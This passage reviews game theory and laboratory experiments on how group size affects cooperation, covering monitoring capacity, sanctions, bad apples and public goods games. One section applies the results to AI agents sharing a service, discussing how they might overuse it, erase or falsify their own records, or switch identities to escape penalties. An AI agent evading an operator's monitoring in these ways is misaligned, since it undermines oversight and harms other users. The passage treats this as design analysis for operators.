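Sugaya and Wolitzky compare all possible signals by channel capacity (C), a measure from information theory. Let X be the list of what every agent did in a round, slips included, and let Y be the signal. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. C is the largest mutual information possible across everything the agents might intend to do. For an alarm that is either on or off, C is at most one bit. If the operator checks whether each of K agents overused the service, C is at most K bits.

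Their main theorem assumes that every agent has at least a probability π of each possible outcome whatever it intends, and that these slips are independent across agents. It then limits how much a member could gain, on average across the group, by deviating in a single round. In any equilibrium, this average gain is at most

√(δ/(1 − δ) × C/N) × κ × u,

where u is the range of possible payoffs in a round and κ = √2 × (1 − 2π)/π depends only on the noise. When (1 − δ)N/C is very large, the limit is close to zero, so nearly all members are already doing what is best for them in the short run. In a linear public goods game, that means they free ride.

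The proof has three steps. First, an agent influences the signal only through its own noisy outcome, so a signal that responds strongly to one agent must carry a lot of information about that agent. Second, because the outcomes are independent, the information about each agent adds up to at most C, or an average of at most C/N per agent. Third, a result from the companion paper, *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), limits the incentives that a group can create with such a weak signal.

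The theorem is of little use for groups of moderate size. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 2, a δ of 0.98 and one bit of information per round, the formula rules out full cooperation only above about 39,000 agents if they slip 10 percent of the time. If they slip 1 percent of the time, the threshold rises to about 6 million. Cooperation could break down in far smaller groups, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

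Whether a group gets more information as it grows depends on what its members observe. If they see only a market price or the level of a shared stock, the information C stays roughly constant, and 1/(1 − δ) must grow at least in proportion to N. In Willis and colleagues' common-pool resource game, members see how many of them cooperated. That count has five possible values in a group of four and 65 in a group of 64, so it carries at most 0.58 bits per member in the small group and 0.09 in the large one. Ratings on eBay and Airbnb include a separate signal about each user, so C grows with the number of users, and size alone does not prevent cooperation.

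A central coordinator cannot make up for missing information. The limit still holds if only a mediator sees the signal and then gives each agent private advice. The limit matters less if few members are tempted to defect. When one seller serves a thousand buyers who would gain nothing by cheating, the group only has to monitor the seller.

Random checks are close to the best use of limited information. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for a scheme that publicly reveals each agent's outcome with a probability of about C/N, provided that (1 − δ)N log N/C goes to zero. The conditions for success and failure therefore differ only by a factor of log N, which is about 4 for 64 agents and 9 for 10,000.

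The extra factor allows for chance variation in the agents' scores. In the proof, the group keeps a running score for each agent over a long block of rounds and settles the rewards in the next block. If any agent's score strays too far by chance, the incentives fail for everyone until the block ends, and a larger group has more scores that could stray. The proof also requires a separate signal about each agent, so that no agent can affect another's score.

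### Punishing everyone or only the offender

A targeted sanction penalises only the defector, while a collective sanction penalises the whole group. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a bad outcome by accident in 10 percent of rounds, so about 100 bad outcomes per round are normal. An agent gains 1 from each of its own bad outcomes. The group uses a collective sanction, penalising all members whenever bad outcomes reach some threshold.

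| Threshold for punishing everyone | Chance of reaching it if nobody defects on purpose | Smallest penalty that deters | Average cost of accidental punishment per member per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 50% | 24 | 12 |
| 130 | 0.13% | 2,100 | 2.8 |
| 190 | less than 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 |

If the threshold is low, the group keeps punishing itself for accidents, and if it is high, a single defection almost never determines whether the group punishes, so the penalty has to be very large to deter anyone. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 2, each agent gains about 0.8 a round from cooperation, which is less than it loses to accidental punishments in any row of the table.

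Targeted sanctions work much better. If the operator checks 20 of the 1,000 agents at random and charges 50 to any that had a bad outcome, the expected penalty for defecting equals the gain of 1. An agent that never defects on purpose loses an average of only 0.1 per round to penalties for accidental bad outcomes.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this is a general problem with collective sanctions. A group cannot penalise its members by more than their future payoffs are worth, which is on the order of 1/(1 − δ), and the penalty it needs grows almost exponentially with N. Cooperation based on collective sanctions is therefore impossible in large groups unless δ is extremely close to 1, even if the group sees every outcome perfectly. They give village commons and a Canadian maple syrup cartel as examples of large groups that penalise offenders individually. They predict that targeted sanctions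 are much more effective in large groups, even when information is scarce, and suggest testing this.

In a group, a reciprocator that stops contributing because of one defector also hurts everyone who contributed. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1988 that the conditions under which reciprocity can evolve become very restrictive as groups grow. Suppose that reciprocators make up 90 percent of a population and continue to contribute only if all the other members of their group do. In a random group of four, a reciprocator has a 73 percent chance of being grouped only with other reciprocators. In a group of 64, the chance is 0.13 percent, so cooperation almost always collapses. More tolerant reciprocators would keep contributing despite a few free riders, but then members gain by free riding as long as only a few do it.

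Later work has qualified this result. In the 1988 model, members either contributed or did not. Takezawa, in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, let members base their contributions on the average of what the others gave, and reports that this change alone significantly alters the outcome. But in the simulations in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, the success of a family of strategies that includes reciprocal ones still depended critically on group size.

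### Cooperation among strangers

The groups above had a fixed membership. Now suppose that agents from a population of N are paired at random each round and cannot tell who their partner is. They still meet in pairs as N grows. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

When agents are anonymous, one that has been cheated cannot find the culprit again. Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) showed that the population can still deter cheating with contagion strategies. All agents cooperate at first, but any agent that meets a defector defects from then on. After one defection, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round, until most of the population defects and the original culprit suffers too. This takes about ten rounds in a population of a thousand and about twenty in a population of a million.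 Wolitzky explains that the threat deters cheating if (1 − δ) log N is small, where δ is the agents' discount factor and N is the population size. Agents in a much larger population therefore need to be only slightly more patient.

However, an agent that meets a defector might prefer to keep cooperating for a while, because each time it defects it spreads the collapse that will later hurt it. Ellison solved this problem by making the punishment milder, for example by letting a public random signal restart cooperation from time to time. In his version, an agent that starts a collapse loses exactly as much as it gains. An agent therefore defects once others are defecting, because it then has less to lose by doing so.

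In 2020, Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky proved a full folk theorem for anonymous random matching. In almost any game, a population of strangers who are patient enough can sustain almost any outcome that gives each member more than it could secure if the others treated it as badly as possible. Agents can even tailor incentives to individuals without knowing names. For example, the plan may call for one particular agent to defect for a long stretch while everyone else cooperates. If a second agent defects as well, the others can eventually tell from how often they meet defectors.

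Wolitzky suspects these results are too good to be true. If each of a thousand agents defects by accident 1 percent of the time, about ten do so every round, and each defection could set off a collapse. Ellison's strategies survive errors that are rare enough for a given population, but not if the population grows while the error rate stays the same. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky studied a version of contagion that tolerates some defections. Its benefits fall faster than those of a fixed partnership as noise or the gain from cheating increases, so it suits low-stakes dealings best.

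### A few agents that always defect

Ellison warned that his strategies would fail if even one "crazy" player always defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that the same is true of any strategy in a large anonymous population if the number of such players is uncertain.

Suppose that each agent in a population of 1,000 has an independent 1 percent chance of being a bad apple, meaning that it always defects. The others are rational and choose whatever strategy pays best. There will be about ten bad apples, but there could easily be seven or thirteen. If a rational agent starts defecting in every round, the population behaves exactly as if it had one more bad apple. That changes the others' behaviour very little, so the agent earns about as much as a bad apple does. But a bad apple earns more than a rational agent whenever rational agents cooperate,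 because it faces much the same partners and never gives up any payoff by cooperating. Rational agents would therefore all prefer to defect in every round, unless they were already defecting nearly all the time.

Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how visible the switch is with a number Δ. This is the largest difference that one extra bad apple makes to the probability of any statement about how many there are, such as "there are more than ten". In a population of 1,000 with a 1 percent chance of bad apples, Δ is about 0.13. Let c be the least by which a defector outearns a cooperator in the same round, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. Then rational agents cooperate at most

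(1 + c)/c × Δ

of the time. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, c is about one third, so the limit is about 4Δ.

| Population size | Largest share of the time that rational agents can cooperate |
|---|---|
| 64 | no limit |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 5% |
| 10 million | 0.5% |

The limit does not depend on δ and applies even when agents see every action perfectly, so neither patience nor better monitoring helps. The argument requires uncertainty about the number of bad apples. If everyone knew there were exactly ten, an eleventh defector would stand out. Even a few bad apples can create enough uncertainty to matter, since Δ is only about 0.37 when a large population has one on average.

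A game is anonymous, in the technical sense used here, if an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action. The linear public goods game is anonymous even if the group publishes every contribution with a name attached. Knowing who the free riders are is useful only if the group can treat them differently, and in this game a member can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which hurts every other member just as much.

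### When the group can single out defectors

In the game of random pairs, agents that recognise each other can refuse to cooperate with partners that have cheated them while still cooperating with others. Cheats then do little harm to cooperation among the rest. But any two agents meet only once every N − 1 rounds on average. With the payoffs above and a δ of 0.98, cheating one partner brings a gain of 1 and future losses worth 49/(N − 1), so the threat of refusal deters cheating only in populations of up to 50.

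In larger populations, agents need to learn from one another's experience. Wolitzky reports that if (1 − δ)N is large and some agents may be bad apples, cooperation fails even when agents recognise their partners. Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can gossip before they play, telling each other what they have heard about everyone else. The patience required then rises only with log N, as with contagion. According to *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), a population could also split into smaller groups that deal only among themselves, but its members would lose some gains from trade.

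*Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) extends the argument to games in which members can treat one another differently. The result depends on whether the group can hold a selfish agent's payoff below the population average. If a selfish agent gets more than the average whatever the others do, punishing it hurts everyone else at least as much, and cooperation fails in large populations for the same reason as before. If the group can hold selfish agents below the average, rational agents have a reason to behave differently from them.

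Fines and rewards differ in this way. Suppose the players in a public goods game can send each other money for a small fee and agree to reward contributors. A player that neither contributes nor pays still does better than average, because the rewards only move money among the others, minus the fees. Rewards among players therefore cannot sustain contributions in a large population with bad apples. Fines that a free rider cannot refuse can sustain them, because they bring its payoff below the average. A single outside payer with enough money can also sustain contributions by paying contributors, provided everyone knows the payer is not a bad apple.

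Cooperation also depends on how much helping benefits bystanders. Suppose that in the game of random pairs, helping costs an agent 1, gives its partner 3 and also benefits every other member of the population. If each bystander gains more than 1, cooperation fails in large populations, because the agents that still help each other also benefit the defector they are trying to exclude. If each gains less than 1, rational agents can keep cooperating if they are patient and see one another's actions. The cut-off is half of the pair's net gain from an act of help, which here is 3 minus 1, or 2.

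### Would the theory hold for AI agents?

These theorems concern abstract players, so applying them to software is an inference. The most obvious difference between people and software is that software can keep complete logs. People are poor at tracking many partners, and *Reciprocity*, a review, reports that their error rate in laboratory tests passed 20 percent when they had to track only ten. A service that logs every request has a separate record of each user. C then grows with N, which removes the main obstacle to cooperation in large groups, as long as the operator can also throttle or fine individual accounts.

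However, logs can show how many requests an agent sent without showing whether its task needed them. If the operator has to investigate to find out, it can again make only a fixed number of checks. Records are also more useful if they show the context of an act. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) found that populations can sustain more kinds of behaviour when an agent's record can reflect what both partners did. If its record shows only its own actions, an agent that refused to help a known cheat may look like a cheat itself.

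Cooperation also depends on who keeps the log. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) studied large populations whose members can edit their own records, and found that members who stay long enough almost never cooperate. An agent that can erase entries can always keep presenting its current record, so its prospects never get worse. It cooperates only when doing so clearly improves its prospects, and since they cannot improve without limit, the number of rounds in which it cooperates is bounded, however long it stays. Pei proves the same for agents that can add false entries, if the true entries are noisy. If agents can only add entries and every defection leaves an accurate mark, full cooperation is possible. A log kept by the service is therefore probably much more useful than a history supplied by the agent.

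Changing identity has the same effect as erasing the whole record. Wolitzky describes Friedman and Resnick's (2001) work on "cheap pseudonyms", where an agent that can leave and return under a new name never has to accept less than a newcomer gets. The population can respond by treating all newcomers badly at first, but this also hurts honest newcomers. In the audit example, the effective penalty falls from 50 to the cost of a new account. If that cost is 5, ten checks a round deter overuse among only 50 users instead of 500. A refundable deposit of 50, or a penalty on the principal instead of the account, would restore the original limit.

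Patience is harder to assess. A single run of an agent may last only a few minutes and have no future payoffs to lose. But its principal may use the same service for years, with thousands of rounds a day, so δ per round could be very close to 1 if the agent acts in its principal's long-term interest. Faster rounds don't necessarily make cooperation easier, though. If rounds become ten times shorter and the monitor collects the same amount of information per hour, 1 − δ and C per round both fall to a tenth, so (1 − δ)N/C stays the same.

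If copies of one model make the same mistakes, the assumption of independent noise fails. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem on channel capacity extends to mistakes that are linked within clusters of agents but independent between clusters. For clusters of m agents, m × C replaces C in the formula. With 10,000 agents split evenly among ten models, m is 1,000 and the limit is about 32 times looser. If all the agents run on one model and all their mistakes are linked, m equals N, so N cancels out and the theorem no longer implies that larger groups do worse.

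In the alarm example, suppose that all copies slip together in 1 percent of rounds and never separately. The alarm then stays silent in 99 percent of rounds at any group size unless someone defects on purpose, so one bit of information is again enough to sustain cooperation. But when the copies slip, they all overload the service at once, and a grim trigger would end cooperation for good. The group would need a rule that forgives shared failures but punishes lone offenders. Real copies also receive different inputs and usually generate their outputs partly at random, so they still make some independent errors, which probably bring back part of the original difficulty.

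Shared models could weaken the bad apples theorem in a similar way. The theorem applies only when one more defector would not be surprising. If 500 agents run on the same model and 499 of them cooperate, the one defector stands out. Sugaya and Wolitzky note in their 2023 paper that the result typically fails when some players' types are especially strongly correlated, because the others can detect a deviation by comparing those players. However, principals give their agents different instructions, and a few may tell theirs to take as much as they can. To the extent that principals choose these instructions independently, the number of defectors is uncertain again, even if every agent runs on the same model.

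## Laboratory experiments with people in groups of different sizes

People usually contribute in the linear public goods game, even though a purely selfish member would give nothing. Small groups typically start by giving 30 to 50 percent of their endowment, then give less as the rounds go on. Experimenters can therefore measure whether larger groups contribute more or less.

### Separating numbers from returns

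Isaac and Walker's 1988 experiment used groups of 4 and 10 and set the marginal per capita return (MPCR) at either 0.3 or 0.75. Each contributed unit is worth 3 to the group both with 4 members at 0.75 and with 10 members at 0.3, and comparing these two conditions showed the crowding effect.

Researchers disagree about what the experiment found on the effect of group size when the MPCR is held constant. Isaac and colleagues later reported no statistically reliable effect, although groups of ten gave slightly more, if anything. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, say the experiment found a strong positive effect at an MPCR of 0.3 and a weak one at 0.75. The experiment included only three groups of ten at each MPCR, so it could hardly settle the question.

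In 1994, Isaac and colleagues reported 87 new experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. When the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each member receives per unit contributed to the group, was 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no visible difference. Raising the MPCR from 0.3 to 0.75 increased contributions in small groups but not in large ones.

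They suggest that people consider how much the others must give before contributing pays off. For each unit a member contributes, the other members must contribute an average of

(1 − MPCR) / (MPCR × (N − 1))

units for that member to do as well as if everyone kept everything. With an MPCR of 0.3, this comes to 0.78 units in a group of four, 0.26 in a group of ten and 0.02 in a group of 100. With an MPCR of 0.75, it is only 0.11 even in a group of four. Once the requirement is close to zero, extra members or a higher MPCR can hardly reduce it further.

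To test this idea, they ran seven groups of 40 with an MPCR of 0.03, which raises the requirement to 0.83. Contributions fell to the low levels typical of small groups with an MPCR of 0.3. Weimann and colleagues note that in the one group that played for cash in a single sitting, contributions had dropped to about 5 percent by the fifth round and zero by the tenth.

Absences make the results for the largest groups harder to interpret. Students logged in over several days, and the software counted anyone who missed a round as contributing nothing. In groups of 100, between 35 and 45 percent of members missed each of the later rounds. In the two groups whose choices Isaac and colleagues plotted, 37 and 39 percent of members contributed nothing in the last round, but many of these apparent free riders may have been absent. Absence reached 60 percent in groups of four with an MPCR of 0.3, which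 could explain part of the gap between small and large groups. But three further groups of 40 played for cash in a single sitting, and they contributed even more than the groups that played for course credit.

Later experiments with an MPCR of 0.3 also found that larger groups did somewhat better. Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, recruited 1,110 people from the general population to play online in groups of 10, 40 and 100. Increasing group size tenfold raised efficiency by 10 percent. Groups of all sizes started at similar levels, but contributions fell more slowly in the larger ones. The share of free riders did not change with size, but the people who contributed gave more in larger groups. Participants still expected more free riding in larger groups.

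Increasing group size may even reduce cooperation when the MPCR is high. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015) compared groups of four and eight. According to Martínez-Martínez and Normann, the larger groups contributed more when the MPCR was low and less when it was high. Weimann and colleagues add that the negative effect appeared only in later rounds.

### Large groups with tiny returns

In most of these experiments, the MPCR was much higher than members of large groups normally face. If 100 members share a benefit worth twice what they put in, each gets back 2 cents for each euro they contribute. Olson doubted that people would contribute when their own share is this small, and Weimann and colleagues tested whether they do.

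None of the researchers' laboratories could seat 100 people, so they connected four in Germany over the internet. Participants could see the other rooms over a silent video link. Each person received 120 cents in each of ten rounds and stayed in the same group throughout. After each round, participants learned their group's average contribution but not what any other member had contributed. The researchers ran eight groups for each combination of group size and MPCR. Groups of eight within a single laboratory contributed an average of 26.1 percent, compared with 26.9 percent for groups of eight spread across the four sites, so connecting the laboratories seems to have made little difference.

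| Group size (N) | MPCR | First round | Tenth round | Average of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

People in the large groups did contribute. Groups of 100 gave 2 to 3 percentage points more than groups of 60, whether the marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 0.02 or 0.04. Doubling the MPCR from 0.02 to 0.04 raised contributions by about 9 points.

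Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups can provide a public good in the same way as small ones. Their main evidence is that groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.04 did not differ significantly from groups of eight with an MPCR of 0.25. However, the larger groups had more to gain, since full contribution would have quadrupled their money but only doubled that of the groups of eight. Among groups that could double their money, contributions averaged 26.9 percent with eight members and 13.4 percent with 100, a statistically significant difference. This is the closest human counterpart to Willis and colleagues' comparison of AI agents, which also fixed the multiplier at 2.

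The researchers later added eight more combinations of group size and MPCR, bringing the total to 5,160 participants. Several of the combinations happen to have the same multiplier:

| Multiplier (N × MPCR) | Average contributions |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12.0% (20 members), 10.3% (30 members), 11.1% (60 members) |
| 2.0 | 26.9% (8 members), 13.4% (100 members) |
| 2.4 | 19.0% (40 members), 20.2% (60 members) |
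| 3.6 | 25.6% (30 members), 26.0% (60 members) |

Between 20 and 60 members, group size made almost no difference to contributions at a given multiplier, even though each member's own return fell by up to two thirds. The multiplier seems to matter more than size in this range. The only large drop in contributions is between groups of 8 and groups of 100. Groups of 30 with a multiplier of 1.8 contributed 19.5 percent, about halfway between the two, so the decline may be gradual.

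### The gap between the MPCR and 1/N

Weimann and colleagues explain their results with a single number, the MPCR minus 1/N. It measures how far a game is from the point where contributing no longer benefits the group, and it equals the group's net gain per member from one contributed unit. For example, if one of 100 members contributes a euro at an MPCR of 0.02, the group receives two euros, a net gain of one euro, or 1 cent per member. In a group of eight with an MPCR of 0.25, the net gain is also one euro, but that is 12.5 cents per member.

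They hypothesize that people contribute more when the mutual benefit of cooperation is obvious, and that a larger gap makes it more obvious. They also expect the effect to level off, because once everyone can see the benefit, making it larger changes little.

This would explain why the two ways of adding members have different effects. With the MPCR fixed at 0.3, the gap grows from 0.05 in a group of four to 0.20 in a group of ten, but only to 0.29 in a group of 100. Contributions should therefore rise at first and then level off. With the MPCR fixed at 0.75, the gap is already 0.50 in a group of four, so adding members should have little effect, as Isaac and Walker found. With the multiplier fixed at 2, the gap is 1/N, so it shrinks from 0.25 with four members to 0.016 with 64, and contributions should fall.

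The additional experiments tested the hypothesis. Groups of 20 with an MPCR of 0.06 have the same gap, 0.01, as groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02. The groups of 20 contributed 12.0 percent on average and the groups of 100 contributed 13.4 percent, which is close given the fivefold difference in size. The researchers also ran 12 sets of regressions comparing the gap with other explanations, including group size alone, the MPCR alone, the multiplier, and the share of members who must contribute for contributors to break even. A curve based on the gap fitted best in eight of the 12 sets, and a variant of that curve fitted best in two more. The break-even share fitted best in the remaining two, which examined individual choices in the first round.

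One reason for caution is that 40 of the 104 groups in the regressions on group averages come from the experiments that suggested the hypothesis. The fitted curve for average contributions peaks at a gap of about 0.09 and becomes negative at about 0.2, so it cannot describe games with larger gaps, including most of those that Isaac and colleagues ran. The researchers also never measured what participants noticed. They changed the payoffs, so people may have responded to the money rather than to how obvious the benefit was.

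### Why contributions fall over time

Contributions declined at every group size in these experiments. Weimann and colleagues explain this with the theory of conditional cooperation, as set out by Fischbacher and Gächter (2010). Many people are willing to contribute if others do too. When they learn that others are giving less than they are, they cut back, which lowers the average and leads others to cut back as well.

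Suppose a quarter of a group's members never contribute, while the rest give half their endowment in the first round and then match the previous round's average. The average contribution falls from 37.5 percent in the first round to 28 percent in the second and 3 percent in the tenth, although three quarters of the group would have kept giving 50 percent if everyone else had. These figures depend on the share of free riders and not on the size of the group, which may be why the decline looks so similar in groups of 8 and 100.

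Luck matters more in small groups than in large ones. If each member has a 25 percent chance of being a free rider, about one in ten groups of eight will have none and would keep contributing at 50 percent, while a group of 100 will almost certainly have at least one. In the experiments, too, the standard deviation of average contributions was 11 percentage points among groups of eight, but only 2 to 3 points among groups of 100. Some small groups will therefore do very well and others very badly, while large groups tend to get similar results.

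Conditional cooperation probably explains only part of the decline. Isaac and colleagues ran longer games with groups of ten whose members had played before. Contributions fell from 57.5 to 6.8 percent when the game lasted 40 rounds, and from 51 to 19.2 percent when it lasted 60. The longer the game, the slower the decline, which would be surprising if people only reacted to past rounds. They may contribute early on partly to encourage others, and stop once too few rounds remain for this to make a difference. But this evidence comes from just three groups. It is also hard to see how encouragement could work in a group of 100, where one person's whole endowment raises the average contribution by only one percentage point. Weimann and colleagues found much the same decline in groups of that size, and they doubt that signalling explains it.

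### When extra contributors add little

Capraro and Barcelo argue in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (2015) that results on how group size affects cooperation conflict because the benefit of full cooperation grows with the group in some games but not in others.

Their own earlier experiments had found both positive and negative effects of group size. In a single-round public goods game with an MPCR of 0.5, people in groups of 40 contributed more than people in groups of four. In their many-player prisoner's dilemma, where the other players split a fixed benefit, people in groups of 11 cooperated less than people in pairs. Each condition had only 60 to 80 participants, and the evidence for the negative effect was fairly weak (p = 0.04). Pairs may also differ from any larger group, because each player in a pair knows exactly who will benefit.

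The new experiment used a game in which the benefit grows with the number of contributors up to a limit. Each contributor gave up 10 cents. The first ten contributors each added 5 cents to everyone's payoff, and any further contributors added nothing. The 1,195 participants, recruited online, were each assigned to one of 12 group sizes from 3 to 100. Cooperation rose by about 1.9 percentage points per extra member up to a group size of 15, then fell by about 0.18 points per extra member up to 100.

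The peak at 15 is less certain than it looks from these figures. The researchers chose the group size with the highest cooperation as the turning point, then fitted one line on each side of it. With about 100 people per group size, one of the 12 sizes was likely to stand out by chance, and choosing it as the turning point exaggerates the rise before it and the fall after it. A single curve fitted to all the data showed no significant effect of group size.

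The larger groups could do as well as the smaller ones with a lower rate of cooperation. Producing the full benefit takes ten contributors, which is everyone in a group of ten but only one member in ten in a group of 100. An eleventh contributor in the larger group loses 10 cents without helping anyone.

In *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019) had the same people play a similar game in groups of different sizes. Volunteers played one round every two weeks, first in groups of 40 and eventually in groups of five, and saw no results until the end. The benefit stopped growing at ten contributors for half of them and at 20 for the other half. Of the 200 people recruited, 107 completed every round.

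Cooperation was higher in larger groups, with no sign of a peak. The fitted odds of cooperating were about 1.8 times as high in a group of 40 as in a group of five. It made no difference whether the benefit stopped growing at 10 or 20 contributors. About half the participants defected every time and 8 or 9 percent cooperated every time, so the effect of size came from the remaining 40 percent or so.

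Because the groups always got smaller over the four months, we cannot separate the effect of size from that of time. If people gradually lost interest in cooperating, the data would look the same. Pereda and colleagues found no evidence that cooperative people were more likely to drop out, but those who stayed may still have changed their behavior. Their result is also compatible with cooperation declining slowly as groups grow. At the rate Capraro and Barcelo estimated, it would fall by only 4 or 5 points between 15 and 40 members, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

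### Combining the experiments

The largest synthesis of this research, *Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), also describes the support for an effect of group size as inconsistent. It covers six decades of experiments on prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. It analyses 2,340 average cooperation rates from 229,528 participants and, separately, experiments that varied some feature of the game within the same study.

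*Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* reports three analyses of group size. Across all 2,340 cooperation rates, larger groups cooperated slightly less, but the difference was well within the range of chance. The result was clearer in 103 comparisons made within the same study, drawn from 60 studies, where cooperation was on average 0.35 standard deviations lower in the larger groups. The third analysis covered 1,110 cooperation rates from linear public goods games and took the marginal per capita return (MPCR) into account. It found slightly more cooperation in larger groups, with borderline statistical significance (p = 0.053).

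These results conflict less than they seem to, because the analyses control for different things. The analysis of all 2,340 rates controls for an index of how well the players' interests agree. The index is the gain from full cooperation divided by the difference between the best and worst payoffs a player could get. In a linear game with an MPCR of 0.3, it rises from 0.13 in a group of four to 0.93 in a group of 64. Controlling for it removes most of the advantage that new members bring when the MPCR is fixed. The analysis of linear games controls for the MPCR instead, which leaves this advantage in.

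The within-study comparisons include any experiment that compared larger with smaller groups, whether or not each member's return fell as the group grew, which probably explains some of the wide variation in results. The researchers estimate that a new comparison could plausibly find cooperation anywhere from 1.36 standard deviations lower to 0.66 higher in the larger group, so the average of −0.35 is a poor guide to any particular case.

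### Repeated games without a known end

Most of the experiments so far had a fixed number of rounds, so reciprocity could not sustain cooperation among selfish players who reason backwards from the last round. Martínez-Martínez and Normann instead ended each game at random, after 60 seconds on average. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment.

In the basic version of the game, each player earned at a rate of 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Between these extremes, a player's payoff depended on the share of the other players who cooperated. The four payoffs were the same in groups of two, three, four, six and nine, so group size did not change the temptation to defect or the value of full cooperation. In each session, 24 people played 21 games, and the software reshuffled the groups for each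 game.

The researchers attribute the lower cooperation in larger groups to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the others will cooperate even though universal cooperation would be an equilibrium. If a player thinks each of the others is 90 percent likely to start by cooperating, the chance that all of them do is 90 percent in a pair and 43 percent in a group of nine. This doubt could hinder cooperation even if everyone is patient and nobody wants to cheat.

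When the researchers changed the payoffs to make defection more tempting or lone cooperation more costly, cooperation fell overall and group size mattered less. Letting some participants choose any level of cooperation between none and full also strongly reduced cooperation, even though they could use small steps to test each other's intentions.

### Familiar partners, punishment and binding commitments

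Anonymity and monitoring are harder to study in large groups, and most of the evidence comes from experiments that did not vary size. *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* reports that people cooperate more when they keep the same partner than when they meet a new one each round, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. This figure comes from only ten studies and shows signs of publication bias, the tendency for journals to publish positive results. The wider comparison between experiments found no such advantage.

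The evidence on punishment is stronger. In 91 studies, cooperation was 0.60 standard deviations higher when the experiment included penalties on specific participants. The effect was larger when people interacted repeatedly with the same partners. Communication raised cooperation by 0.46 standard deviations in 76 studies. These averages do not show whether punishment or communication works as well in a group of 50 as in a smaller one, or whether the advantage of targeted over collective sanctions grows with group size, as Sugaya and Wolitzky predict.

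One recent experiment did vary group size and found that even groups of eight struggled to agree on binding rules. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) gave groups of 4, 8 and 12 people the option of committing to contribute. Members first said whether they were willing to commit. The willing members then voted, and the commitment took effect only if they all agreed. Those who stayed out could still choose whether to contribute.

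The multiplier was 2.4 at every group size, and each member had 10 units to contribute. If everyone committed, each member earned 23 after a fee of 1, compared with 10 if nobody contributed. Half the group could gain by committing even if the other half free rode. Groups of 4 often reached a binding agreement, but groups of 8 and 12 almost never did.

One reason is that a member can gain by refusing to commit. If all the others commit, a member who stays out and contributes nothing earns 28 in a group of four and 32 in a group of 12, compared with 23 for joining. When everyone volunteered, large groups approved the agreement as readily as small ones, but the members of large groups almost never all volunteered.

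The unanimity rule was the other obstacle. When nearly everyone volunteered, most participants were happy to go ahead even though a few people had stayed out, but a small minority strongly objected. Objectors were about equally common at every group size, so a larger group was more likely to include at least one. For example, if each volunteer has a 10 percent chance of objecting, a vote among three succeeds 73 percent of the time and a vote among ten only 35 percent. Olson had warned that pledges requiring everyone's signature would fail because members would hold out for a better deal, but these objectors blocked the agreement even though they could not bargain for anything.

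Detemple and Kosfeld also found that the larger groups contributed less than the lack of agreements alone would predict. This fits the other evidence on games with a fixed multiplier, since each member's own return per unit contributed fell from 0.6 in groups of four to 0.2 in groups of 12.

### Unequal stakes

On average, groups whose members all faced the same conditions cooperated about as much as groups whose members faced different ones. *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* reports a difference of 0.01 standard deviations across 135 comparisons from 39 studies. Groups counted as unequal if any feature of the game differed between participants, such as what they had to give or what they got back. Results varied widely between studies, so inequality may well increase cooperation in some games and reduce it in others.

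These experiments do not refute Olson's argument about members who gain so much from a good that they would pay for it alone. In a social dilemma, even the member who gains most from the good does better by not contributing, so the experiments include no members of the kind Olson described.

People may also object to inequality that cooperation creates. In the commitment experiment, members who had bound themselves earned 11 units less than any outsider who contributed nothing. They still earned more than they would have without an agreement if more than about half the group had joined. The minority who voted against such agreements gave up money to avoid being worse off than free riders. Detemple and Kosfeld explain this with a standard model in which people dislike earning less than others.

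### The limits of groups of 100 students

Using students as participants is probably not a serious problem, because the meta-analysis found no significant difference between students and other people, and Diederich and colleagues found a positive effect of size in the general population. A bigger problem is that experimenters removed most of the advantages that small groups normally have. In the study by Weimann and colleagues, even members of a group of eight could not talk to each other or find out who had contributed. The researchers point out that such anonymous games describe large groups much better than small ones. Their comparison therefore tests whether a smaller personal return discourages people, but not whether cooperation suffers as groups become too large for members to keep track of each other.

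Participants also knew the exact size of the group, the return on each contribution and the average amount others had given. In a real group of thousands, many members would not know whether their contributions had any effect. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about Olson's concern that members of large groups stop noticing one another's contributions.

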